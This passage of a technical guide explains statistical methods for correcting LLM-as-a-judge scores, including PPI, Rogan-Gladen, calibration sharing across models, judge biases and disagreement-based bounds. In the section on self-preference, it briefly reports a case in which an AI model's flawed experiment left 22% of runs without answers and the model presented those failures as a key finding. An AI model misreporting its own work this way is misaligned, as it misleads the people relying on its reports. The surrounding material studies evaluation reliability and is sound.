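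In the 100 essays of the first section, the human examiners passed 60 and the judge passed 66, so the shift is −6 points. If the judge then passes 70% of a very large set of essays, the PPI estimate of the share that are correct is 64%, and the Rogan-Gladen estimate is (0.70 − 0.30)/0.60, or 66.7%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives a third estimate, which has the smallest possible variance in large samples. It replaces each verdict with the probability that a human would pass the essay given that verdict. Of the 66 essays that the judge passed, 54 were correct (82%). Of the 34 that it failed, 6 were correct (18%). If the judge passes 70% of the large set, the estimate is 0.70 × 54/66 + 0.30 × 6/34, or 62.6%.

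The three methods use the same data but differ in how much they adjust for the gap between the judge's pass rate on the labelled essays, 66%, and on the large set, 70%. All start from the human figure of 60%, and for each point of the gap Rogan-Gladen adds 1.67 points (1/J), PPI adds 1 and the efficient estimator adds 0.64. If the 100 essays are a random sample from the large set, a four-point gap could easily arise by chance, and a large adjustment for it mostly adds noise. Chen and colleagues prove that, under random sampling, PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. A refined version called PPI++ estimates the best multiplier from the data. For two-valued verdicts, PPI++ is equivalent to the efficient estimator in large samples. So is ordinary maximum likelihood, which finds the accuracy and error rates that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable.

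But the large set may come from a different population. Suppose a developer calibrated the judge on an old model's essays, 60% of them correct, and now uses it to grade a new model with a true accuracy of 80%. The judge passes 78% of the new essays. PPI subtracts its 6 points and gives 72%, while Rogan-Gladen gives 80%, provided the judge's error rates have stayed the same. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, PPI became biased whenever the calibration set had a different share of correct answers from the test set, and Rogan-Gladen did not. The choice depends mainly on where the labels came from. The efficient estimator is better if they came from a random sample of the outputs being scored. Rogan-Gladen is better if they came from an old calibration set or one deliberately filled with hard cases.

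Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges of Claude Opus 4 against three other models. Each comparison had 414 to 494 human votes, and the methods could use only a tenth of them. The 90% intervals from Rogan-Gladen were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, so they excluded almost no possible values. Those from PPI were 0.35 to 0.44 wide, and those from the efficient estimator were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. By the textbook formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so the judges, which had a J of only 0.14 to 0.46, seem to have added almost no precision.

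### When the error rates are only known within bounds

With few labels, maximum likelihood can produce implausible error rates because they happen to fit the verdicts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) finds the failure rate and the two error rates that best explain all the labels and verdicts together, but restricts the error rates to set intervals.

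Shen and colleagues compute the bounds from the labelled items, though they could also come from outside knowledge about the judge. The bounds are 75% credible intervals, which contain the true rate with 75% probability if every rate was equally likely beforehand. If a judge caught 9 of 10 labelled failures, the interval for the rate at which it catches failures is about 0.71 to 0.94. If it caught 90 of 100, the interval narrows to about 0.86 to 0.93.

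The method accepts a little bias in return for less variance. Shen and colleagues analyse the extreme case in which someone fixes the error rates at slightly wrong values. As data accumulate, the reduction in variance shrinks but the bias stays, so the constrained estimate is better with little data and worse with a lot. If a model fails on 5% of prompts, misstating the judge's false alarm rate by one point adds 19 times as much bias as misstating the rate at which it catches failures, because the false alarm rate applies to the 95% of responses that aren't failures. This analysis doesn't cover the intervals that Shen and colleagues use in practice, which they compute from the same labels that enter the estimate.

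On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the efficient estimator and PPI++. Mean squared error is usually inversely proportional to the number of labels, so the largest reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more labels. Applying the method separately to items grouped by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

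The table compares the methods. The third column is calculated from the variance formulas, assuming that the example judge scores a model with a true accuracy of 50% and that the supply of verdicts is unlimited.

| Method | What has to hold | Labels for a 95% interval 0.1 wide | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | Labelled items are a random sample | 380 | – |
| Rogan-Gladen | Error rates are the same on both sets | 640 | Interval 0.76–0.96 wide on Arena votes (Chen and colleagues) |
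| PPI | Labelled items are a random sample | 290 | 0.35–0.44 on the same votes |
| Efficient estimator, PPI++ | Labelled items are a random sample | 240 | 0.27–0.30 on the same votes |
| Bounded error rates | Random sample, and bounds that contain the true rates | – | Up to 9% less squared error than the efficient estimator (Shen and colleagues) |

### Why a judge rarely saves more than half the labels

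Going from 380 labels to 240 is a modest saving for an unlimited number of free verdicts. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that it can't be much larger when the model is at least as good as its judge. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. However many verdicts there are, they can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most

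1 / (1 − ρ²)

For the example judge and a model with a true accuracy of 50%, ρ² is 0.375 and the limit is 1.6, the ratio of 380 to 240. No unbiased method that uses only the labels and verdicts can exceed this limit, and PPI++ reaches it.

The main theorem shows that ρ² is at most 1/2 when labels and verdicts are binary and the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right. The judge can then at most double the effective number of labels, so an evaluation that needs 1,000 human labels without a judge needs at least 500 with one.

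The previous section's two judges illustrate why. Both had 90% agreement on a set of 100 answers, 90 of them good, but the multiplier is 1 for the judge that passes everything and about 1.25 for the selective one. A third judge with 90% agreement might catch all 10 bad answers but also fail 10 good ones, which gives a multiplier of 1.8. Even then, half of the answers it fails are good. A strong model makes few mistakes, so a judge that makes just as many gives little information about which of the model's answers are bad.

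Dorner and colleagues measured ρ for various judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using each judge's own answers as the key. The multiplier stayed below 2 except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a plain verdict helped a little. With this change, the multiplier slightly exceeded 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged a model 5% less accurate than itself, but not when it judged one that was stronger or nearly as strong.

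These models are old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it grades. The most promising way around its limit is to find tasks where judging is much easier than answering, for example because the judge has a reference solution. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 2/ε, so a judge that makes a fifth as many mistakes could in principle multiply the labels by 10. The limit doesn't apply to a model that is right less than half the time, since the judge's agreement can't then be both above 50% and below the model's score. It also doesn't apply to biased methods, such as the one by Shen and colleagues, though the gains they measured are small.

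Another option is to choose more carefully which items people label. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) treats the human-rated items as a planned subsample of those the judge has rated. It works out how many human and judge ratings a study needs, and shows the benefit of collecting more human ratings where the judge's ratings predict them poorly. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, though, adding a judge to an evaluation that already sampled by group rarely helped more than doubling the number of human labels would have for top models.

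Reusing labels would reduce the labeling work the most. The example judge's 640 calibration labels are a lot for one model, but they come to about 13 per model if the same error rates apply to fifty. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since it assumes that every model needs its own labels. Dorner and colleagues think this assumption is correct, because a judge's bias can vary greatly between models.

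*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends that people planning a study use a judge with a ρ² of at least 0.4, which gives the precision of about 1.5 times as many human labels. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, the figure would be 1.67, so the 1.5 seems to assume that people label about one in six items.

### Counting repeated criticisms in peer review

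*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) examines how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make the same criticism. The researchers split human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into single criticisms, then paired criticisms from different reviewers. This gave 65,704 pairs, too many for people to check, so GPT-5.4 judged whether the two criticisms in each pair made the same point about the same part of the paper. On 164 hand-labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968, so its J was 0.84.

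After the Rogan-Gladen correction, about 21% of pairs from two different AI reviewers were similar, compared with about 3% of pairs from two human reviewers. The correction matters most for the human pairs. With these error rates, the judge would have called about 6% of them similar, and roughly half of those would have been false alarms. For the AI pairs, misses and false alarms nearly cancel, so the raw figure would have been about right. Without the correction, AI reviewers would have seemed to repeat each other about three and a half times as often as human reviewers do, instead of about six times.

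Rogan-Gladen was also the right method here. The judge's overall accuracy on the hand-labelled pairs was 92.7%, which together with the other two rates implies that about 43% of those pairs were similar, a far higher share than among the pairs it later judged. PPI would have used the average error on this unrepresentative set to correct the 6%, adding nearly 4 points and moving the estimate further from the truth.

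Kim and colleagues computed their intervals by repeatedly resampling the papers and allowing for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. That allowance matters because the specificity seems to rest on about three false alarms among 94 dissimilar pairs. If the actual false alarm rate were 6% instead of 3%, which is possible given so few errors, the corrected overlap between human reviewers would be close to zero, while the overlap between AI reviewers would still be about 18%. So AI reviewers do seem to repeat each other much more than people do, but the ratio of six seems unreliable.

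### A judge that reported no defects

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic check, which they call the gate, passes or fails each test conversation. It failed none of the 100 conversations in one batch, but a person who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as problems with the contents of the cart or with confirming an order.

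Here a "positive" is a defect, and the observed rate is zero, so the numerator of the Rogan-Gladen formula is q0 − 1. This can't be above zero, so the corrected defect rate is zero or negative whatever the sensitivity. If the gate never reacts to defects of this kind, its sensitivity is 0, its specificity is 1 and its J is 0. The formula then becomes 0/0, and every true defect rate fits the data equally well.

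A count of zero can still limit the defect rate if the gate's sensitivity is known to be above zero. Suppose people had established that a gate catches 20% of defective conversations and never raises a false alarm. Zero flags in 100 conversations would then put the flag rate below about 4% and the true defect rate below about 20%. The zero count can't itself establish that the gate catches any defects.

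The judge had detected many of the problems. In a later set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described faults in confirming orders or tracking the cart, but the scoring rubric covered only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, and the judge filed 113 of the 114 under tone of voice. The judge's notes and scores could not have changed the result, because the developers had never connected the gate to the scores. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. More calibration labels would have shown that the gate did not detect these defects, but to measure how common they were, the developers would have needed to use the judge's notes or have people read the conversations.

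## Do a judge's error rates stay the same from one model to the next?

Using one set of 640 calibration labels for fifty models makes the Rogan-Gladen correction cheap, but it works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on all fifty. Once we know whether a response is correct, knowing which model wrote it must tell us nothing more about the verdict:

P(verdict | true label, model) = P(verdict | true label)

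A biased judge can have the same error rates for every model if its biases affect every model alike. For example, overrating long answers would lower the judge's specificity, but by the same amount for models that write equally long answers. The error rates would differ if one model wrote longer answers than another.

Suppose a judge fails 10% of Model A's correct answers and 20% of Model B's, perhaps because B's explanations are less clear. The judge also passes 20% of each model's incorrect answers.

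| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 65% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Raw score | 62% | 59% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 60% | 55.7% |
| Corrected with own error rates | 60% | 65% |

B is the better model by 5 points, but A's raw score is 3 points higher. A developer with calibration labels only for A would correct both scores using the judge's error rates on A, which would widen A's lead to 4.3 points. Even if the judge treated B less harshly, the raw scores would still put A ahead as long as the judge's sensitivity on B was below about 0.85.

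Shared error rates can't repair a wrong order. The correction subtracts the same number from both raw scores and divides both by the same J, so, as Fiedler derives:

corrected difference = raw difference / J

If J is positive, the corrected difference has the same sign as the raw one, and the correction only stretches the gap. (When the correction improved the ranking of six models in the previous section, each model had its own calibration votes.)

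The confidence interval allows for uncertainty in J, but not for the possibility that J is different for B. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect calibration responses from A and an unlimited number of test responses, Fiedler's variance formula gives a 95% interval for B's lead of about −4.9 to −3.7 points, which excludes the true lead of +5.

### Position, length and style

A judge that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites later work showing that this can change which model ranks higher. Suppose a judge picks the better answer 90% of the time when it comes first and 70% of the time when it comes second. Two models each give a better answer than the same reference model half the time. If the first model's answers always come first and the second model's always come second, their raw win rates are 60% and 40%. Correcting the second model's win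 rate with the first model's error rates lowers it to 17%.

Putting each model in each slot equally often fixes this. The judge is still as biased, but its sensitivity and specificity are now 0.8 for both models. Zheng and colleagues' rule of showing every pair in both orders balances the slots within each pair.

Grading one answer at a time avoids slots. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of setting up such judges on four sets of expert-graded responses, including essays and long biology answers. The simplest method, a single rubric, reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline judges and did better than more elaborate methods. A more accurate judge's error rates also can't vary as much between models. If its sensitivity and specificity are at least 0.95 on every model, neither can differ by more than 0.05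 from one model to another.

Length is harder to balance, because a wordy model's answers are long in either slot. A judge might pass 95% of correct long answers and 85% of correct short ones, but also 40% of incorrect long answers and 20% of incorrect short ones. If Model A writes long answers a fifth of the time and Model B four fifths of the time, and both are 60% accurate, their raw scores are about 62% and 70%. Correcting B's score with A's error rates raises it to 73%, further from its true accuracy.

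An answer's length affects some judges more than others. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compares four LLM judges and finds a length bias in three of them but not in the fourth, Skywork, possibly because it was trained differently. A developer therefore has to check for this bias in the particular judge they use.

Lee and colleagues suggest measuring separate error rates for short and long responses, correcting the score within each group and then combining the groups. In the example this recovers 60% for both models. They propose it as future work and don't test it. The method leaves fewer calibration labels for each group, and it helps only with features that someone recorded.

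Style is one feature that is hard to record. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared judges' scores with a standard set by three other models. It swapped the order of the answers and limited their length to keep order and length biases out of the result. A judge's preference for its own answers still depended on the style of the answers and on the data used in the later stages of the judge's training, and changing either could reduce the preference.

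### Does a judge prefer its own answers?

A language model tends to assign high probability to its own writing. If a judge gives higher grades to text it finds more probable, it will be too lenient with its own answers, even if it doesn't recognize that it wrote them. It may also be too lenient with answers from models that had similar training. *Who Judges Matters* tests for this family preference with judges that never grade their own answers, and checks how the preference changes after accounting for the probability the judge assigns to each response.

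A judge that scores its own answers higher or lower than other models' answers is not necessarily biased, because its answers may be better or worse. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compares these scores for ten recent judges. On average, Kimi K2.6 scored its own work 1.09 points higher than other models' work and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 points higher, but Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B 0.90 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for differences in answer quality. Labels that name the author did bias judges, in both directions, so hiding the author's name seems a sensible precaution.

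Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out another problem. A judge that answered a question wrongly may not know enough to tell that its answer is wrong. If it then votes at random, it will choose its own bad answer half the time, and earlier studies would have counted those votes as self-preference. Their test has four steps:

1. Find a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer, according to an answer key or a panel of other models.
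2. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over the reference.
3. Replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that also loses to the reference, and record the probability again.
4. Average the difference between the two probabilities over many questions.

Step 2 measures how often the judge wrongly passes its own bad answers, and step 3 measures how often it wrongly passes another model's bad answers. The difference between these two rates is the gap in the judge's specificity between the two judged models.

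Roytburg and colleagues applied the test to 16 models on nine datasets, repeating the experiments of four earlier papers. The difference was zero or negative in 44% of cases, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. The paper's introduction attributes an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to uncertainty, but its abstract gives the same figure for a different quantity. Asking judges to reason step by step before voting did little to reduce the remaining self-preference.

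Results for one family of models, on the general requests in AlpacaEval, show how much the control can change the picture:

| Judge | Chance of voting for its own losing answer | Excess over other models' losing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 |

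The smallest judge performs close to chance no matter who wrote the answer, even though it looks the most biased. The largest votes for about 22% of its own losing answers and about 10% of other models' losing answers, so its specificity is about 0.78 on its own answers and 0.90 on theirs.

This trend may reflect differences in answer quality rather than favouritism. The test matches answers by whether they lost to the reference, not by how badly. A strong model's losing answers may have lost narrowly, while the replacements may come from weaker models and be much worse. A fair judge would then choose its own losing answers more often than the replacements. For the smallest judges, the replacements may be better than their own answers, which would explain the slightly negative figures. Matching answers by a finer measure of quality would help separate the two explanations.

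Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce a model's preference for its own answers and could make it stronger.

A judge may also rate its own work too highly because it doesn't see the flaws. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested GPT-6 Astra on tasks from the group's own work. In one experiment, the model set a limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was evaluating. A judge that misses such a flaw in its own work might also miss it in other models' work. Roytburg and colleagues' test would distinguish this from favouritism by checking whether the judge is just as lenient with another model's equally flawed work.

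Even if a judge favours no model, its uncertainty about hard questions can make its error rates differ between models. A weak model gets both easy and hard questions wrong, whereas a strong model's few mistakes are mostly on hard questions, where the judge is also least reliable. The judge would then accept a larger share of the strong model's wrong answers, so its specificity would be lower for that model.

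### From a mismatch to a wrong score

Fiedler gives a formula for the error that results from correcting one model with another's error rates. Write θ for the new model's true accuracy, Δq1 and Δq0 for the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the new model minus those on the calibrated model, and J for the judge's J on the calibrated model. With a large calibration set, the error is:

error = [θ·Δq1 − (1 − θ)·Δq0] / J

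For Model B in the opening example, this is 0.65 × (−0.1)/0.7, or −9.3 points, which takes B from 65% to 55.7%. The sensitivity gap is weighted by the share of the model's answers that are correct, and the specificity gap by the share that are incorrect. For a model that is 90% accurate, a gap in sensitivity causes nine times as much error as an equal gap in specificity.

Because of the minus sign, some biases distort the score more than others. If a model's answers are easier to judge, sensitivity and specificity both rise and the two terms partly cancel. If the judge is lenient with a model, it passes more of that model's good answers and more of its bad ones. Sensitivity then rises, specificity falls, and both terms inflate the score. A preference for long answers, answers in the first slot or the judge's own style is a form of leniency.

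PPI++ has the same problem if it uses another model's labels. When the labels come from the model under test, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed multiplier of the gap in pass rates, so PPI++ can choose the multiplier that gives the least variance. As J approaches zero, so does this multiplier, and the method uses the human labels alone. When the labels come from a different model, the multiplier has to correct for the difference in accuracy between the two models. Only 1/J does this correctly, and using it makes PPI++ identical to Rogan-Gladen.

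Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points, using a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity. In one set of simulations, J was 0.05 higher on the better model. Even with this small gap and a moderately good judge, the 95% intervals from shared calibration contained the true difference less than 95% of the time, and they contained it less often as J fell. In another set, J was 0.3 on one model and between 0.3 and 0.6 on the other. At the largest gap, the shared correction was further from the truth than the uncorrected scores. Giving each model its own Rogan-Gladen correction removed much of the bias but added a lot of noise. PPI++ with each model's own labels performed well throughout.

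### Gemma and Qwen on MMLU-Pro

Real judges can be worse than the simulated ones. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Each model wrote out its reasoning, and a program deleted the final answer letter. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, then decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key supplied the true labels, so Fiedler knew the real difference between the models.

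Fiedler calibrated on a random third of the questions and tested on the rest. For shared calibration, Fiedler used only the labels on Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were a developer's current model and Gemma an unlabelled challenger. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points. "Own rates" needs twice as many labels as the other two corrections.

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma / Qwen | True lead | Raw scores | Corrected with Qwen's rates | Corrected with own rates | PPI++ |
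|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 / 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | 0.64 / 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 / 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 / 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |
| Law, Mistral Large | 0.14 / 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
| Law, Gemma 4 | 0.39 / 0.49 | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | −5.6 | +1.0 |
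| Engineering, Mistral Large | 0.34 / 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.4 |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 | 0.37 / 0.43 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +2.3 | +5.5 |

In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6% and Qwen's was 71.8%. Mistral Large's J was 0.094 on Gemma and 0.382 on Qwen, and its raw scores put Qwen ahead by 12.7 points. Correcting both models' scores with Qwen's error rates increased Qwen's lead to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points, and put Gemma's accuracy at 24%. The other judge's results also reversed the order with apparent confidence.

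Most of the biology gap is in sensitivity. Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, while its specificity was low on both models (0.40 and 0.35). The second judge also passed 74.6% of Gemma's correct answers, which suggests that the cause was something about the answers rather than a quirk of one judge. Family preference doesn't explain the gap, because Gemma 4 was harsher on a model from its own family than on Qwen.

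The design of the test may be part of the cause. The judges had to say whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, but the key records only whether the final letter was right. If Gemma often chose the right letter after weak or incomplete reasoning, a judge that followed its instructions would fail those answers, and those failures would count as the judge's errors. The scores would still be wrong as estimates of accuracy, but the rubric or the key would need to change instead of the judge.

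None of the corrections works well in biology. Giving each model its own Rogan-Gladen correction avoids a confident mistake, but with Mistral Large the interval runs from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ ranks the models correctly with both judges but puts Gemma's lead at about three times its true size. With twice as many labels, the PPI++ intervals are narrower and miss the true value for both judges. These results come from a single random split of the questions, so an unlucky calibration set may explain part of the error.

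Some of the good results are accidental. When Mistral Large judged law answers, it gave the two models raw scores of 72% and 70%, but their true accuracies were 33% and 31%. The 2.5-point lead in its raw scores is almost exactly right because it overrated both models by about 39 points and the errors cancelled.

### Which change the correction can handle

Lee and colleagues find that Rogan-Gladen stays unbiased when the test set has a different share of correct answers. This doesn't contradict Fiedler, because the two papers consider different changes. Lee and colleagues vary the share of correct responses, P(true label), and assume that the judge's error rates, P(verdict | true label), stay the same. In their simulation, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on both sets. Fiedler studies what happens when the error rates change.

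The disagreement is over how often the error rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues defend their assumption by saying developers usually use the same judge and prompt on both sets. That keeps the judge fixed but not the responses it reads, and they acknowledge that length, style or type of prompt could break the assumption. Their experiment with real votes doesn't test the assumption across models, because they calibrated the judge separately for each model.

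Fiedler's results also suggest that developers who have only one model can't assume a judge's error rates stay the same across subjects. When Mistral Large judged Gemma's answers, its J was 0.40 in maths, 0.34 in engineering, 0.14 in law and 0.09 in biology. Calibration labels from maths questions would not have been valid for biology, even with the same judge, prompt and model.

### Checking before sharing

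Fiedler recommends measuring J on each model before sharing calibration, and reporting the difference, ΔJ, with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against sharing, but including zero is only a necessary condition, not a sufficient one. In the maths results, both intervals for ΔJ included zero, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were nearly tied.

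ΔJ can also miss a difference in leniency, because J adds sensitivity and specificity, and leniency raises the first while lowering the second. In the example of the two slots, J is 0.6 on both models, so ΔJ is zero, but sharing calibration still lowers one model's score by 33 points. In engineering, Mistral Large's specificity was 0.16 lower on Gemma than on Qwen, with an interval that clearly excluded zero. Its sensitivity was slightly higher on Gemma, which offset part of the gap, and the interval for ΔJ included zero. The shared correction then gave Gemma a lead of 21 points when the true lead was about 1. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would have revealed the problem.

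These checks use up some of the labels that sharing was meant to save. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 on Model A and 0.8 on Model B, a developer needs about 200 correct responses from each, which means labelling about 630 responses in total. With separate random samples from the two models, showing that B is better would take about 2,900 human labels without a judge, or about 1,700 with PPI++ and unlimited judge verdicts. So a developer often has enough labels to detect that the error rates differ, but too few to compare the models reliably. In that case, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the estimator with the most favourable result.

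If a judge's error rates turn out to be stable across a group of models, the developer can use the same calibration for all of them in later evaluations. A new model needs its own check, because its answers may be longer or written differently, or its mistakes may be on harder questions.

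## What can disagreement between judges prove without an answer key?

The corrections in the last two sections all use human labels. Suppose an evaluator has none, only the verdicts of two judges on the same answers. If one judge passes an answer and the other fails it, they can't both be perfect, and the evaluator knows this without reading the answer. If the judges agree on every answer, the evaluator can't tell how accurate they are, because both may be right every time or wrong every time.

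Corrada-Emmanuel builds a logic of unsupervised evaluation (assessing judges from their verdicts alone) on this asymmetry. It starts with every set of grades the judges could have earned and rules out those that contradict their verdicts, without estimating how good the judges are.

Agreement between judges does not prove that they are right, and models can be consistently wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how consistently models from two frontier families answered financial questions under ten kinds of variation. Of all the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8, and in 77.7% of those the model had collapsed onto a single answer. A check based on agreement would have missed most of these errors, although the study measured each model's agreement with itself, and separate judges may share fewer mistakes.

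### Every possible answer key

We can summarise an answer key by counting how many items have each label. Ten pass/fail answers allow only 11 summaries, from no correct answers to ten. With three labels and 25 items, there are 351. The evaluator doesn't know which summary is true, but if the test has a key, its summary is on the list of possible summaries. So whatever holds for every summary on the list also holds for the true key. NTQR's *The Algebra and Geometry of the Axioms of Unsupervised Evaluation* treats the completeness of this list as the basis of the whole method. The drawback is that a summary shows how many answers are correct but not which ones.

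Once we assume a summary, the judge's confusion matrix has to fit it. As in the first section, Q counts the labels in the key and R counts the judge's verdicts, so R(v,t) is the number of times it gave verdict v to an item with true label t. Then:

- each row adds up to the key: Σ over v of R(v,t) = Q(t)
- each column adds up to the verdicts: Σ over t of R(v,t) = R(v)

The evaluator can see the column totals but has to assume the row totals.

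On the ten-item test from the first section, the judge answered "a" four times and "b" six times. An evaluation of this judge consists of three unknown numbers: the a's in the key, the a's it got right and the b's it got right. If the key has Q(a) a's, there are (Q(a) + 1)(11 − Q(a)) possible pairs of values for the other two numbers. Adding these up over the 11 possible values of Q(a) gives 286 possible evaluations before anyone looks at the verdicts.

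The judge can't have got more than four a's or six b's right, which leaves 210 possibilities. (One passage of Corrada-Emmanuel's paper misprints the earlier count and this one as 285 and 235.) The column totals leave only 35. The judge got between zero and four of its a's right and between zero and six of its b's, so there are five possible values for the first number and seven for the second. Each of the 5 × 7 combinations fixes the number of a's in the key.

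The reduction is larger on longer tests. The judge in the first section passed 66 of 100 essays and failed 34, so only 67 × 35 = 2,345 of the 176,851 evaluations remain possible, a little over 1%. But a single judge's totals put no limit on its overall accuracy. The remaining evaluations always include one in which the judge is right about everything, because the key might match its verdicts exactly, and with two labels they also include one in which it is wrong about everything. To get a limit, we need a second judge marked against the same key.

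### Matching two judges' verdicts item by item

If the evaluator knows which verdicts belong to the same item, there is more to count. Write N(v,w) for the number of items to which the first judge gave verdict v and the second gave w, and N(v,w,t) for how many of those have true label t. The pair equations have the same form as before:

- Σ over t of N(v,w,t) = N(v,w)
- Σ over v and w of N(v,w,t) = Q(t)

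Adding N(v,w,t) over one judge's verdicts gives the other judge's confusion matrix, so the single-judge equations still hold.

For two labels, Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, derive one further equation for each pair of judges. It has a simple equivalent. When two judges disagree on a pass/fail item, exactly one of them is right. When they agree, both are right or neither is. So if they disagree on D items and are both right on B:

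(first judge's right verdicts) + (second judge's right verdicts) = D + 2B

When two judges choose between the same two verdicts, exactly one of them is right on each item where they disagree. Where they agree, they could both be right on anywhere from none to all of the items. If d is the share of items on which they disagree, the average of their two accuracies therefore lies between d/2 and 1 − d/2.

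When two judges choose between two labels and disagree on 20% of items, their average accuracy can be anywhere from 10% to 90%, so the disagreement doesn't prove that either judge is poor. For example, if a set has 50 good essays and 50 bad ones, the first judge might mislabel five of each and the second a different five of each. They would disagree on 20 essays, yet both would be 90% accurate on good essays and on bad ones. The disagreement does prove that they can't both be more than 90% accurate overall. With three or more labels, their average accuracy still can't exceed 90%, but it can fall below 10% because two judges can disagree and both be wrong.

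Corrada-Emmanuel wants to apply the same reasoning to the human experts who supply answer keys. A paper would report the highest accuracy that all its experts could have on every label, given their disagreements, rather than only that they agree 80% of the time. The MT-Bench experts agreed 81% of the time when ties were excluded, so their average accuracy on those comparisons was at most 90.5%. With ties counted, they agreed 63% of the time, which lowers the limit to 81.5%. Unlike the estimate of 89% in the second section, these limits don't assume that the experts err independently. But the same votes would also fit much less accurate experts, and a reader could easily mistake "consistent with 90% accuracy" for evidence of 90% accuracy.

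Listing every evaluation that the verdicts don't rule out soon becomes impractical. For three judges, three labels and 20 items, NTQR's *The Possible and Consistent Evaluation Sets* counts about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ possible evaluations for one summary of the key, before the verdicts rule any out. Checking whether any acceptable evaluation remains doesn't require the full list. NTQR's *Logic tools to make your AI safer* describes this check as a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem, which a computer can solve in under a second.

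### The no-knowledge alarm

Corrada-Emmanuel's "no-knowledge alarm" is based on that narrower question. The evaluator chooses an accuracy that every judge must exceed on every label, say 50%. A program then checks, for each possible answer key, whether all the judges could have met that requirement. If no key allows this, the alarm fires, and at least one judge must have fallen short, though the alarm doesn't identify which one.

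The version in NTQR uses only each judge's totals, not the matched verdicts, and this makes it possible to work out by hand when it will fire. Write m(l) for the smaller of the two judges' counts for label l. A judge can't be right about a label more often than it uses it. So if the key contains Q(l) items with that label, the judge who used it less has an accuracy on it of at most m(l)/Q(l). For both judges to exceed a required accuracy x, we need

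m(l) > x · Q(l) for every label in the key.

Adding these up over the labels, and remembering that the Q(l) add up to the number of items Q, gives

x < [m(a) + m(b) + …] / Q

The two judges can't both have accuracy above the right-hand side on every label. Suppose one judge passes 9 of 10 answers and the other passes 2. The smaller pass count is 2 and the smaller fail count is 1, so the right-hand side is 3/10. Whichever answers are actually good, at least one judge is at most 30% accurate on either the good answers or the bad ones.

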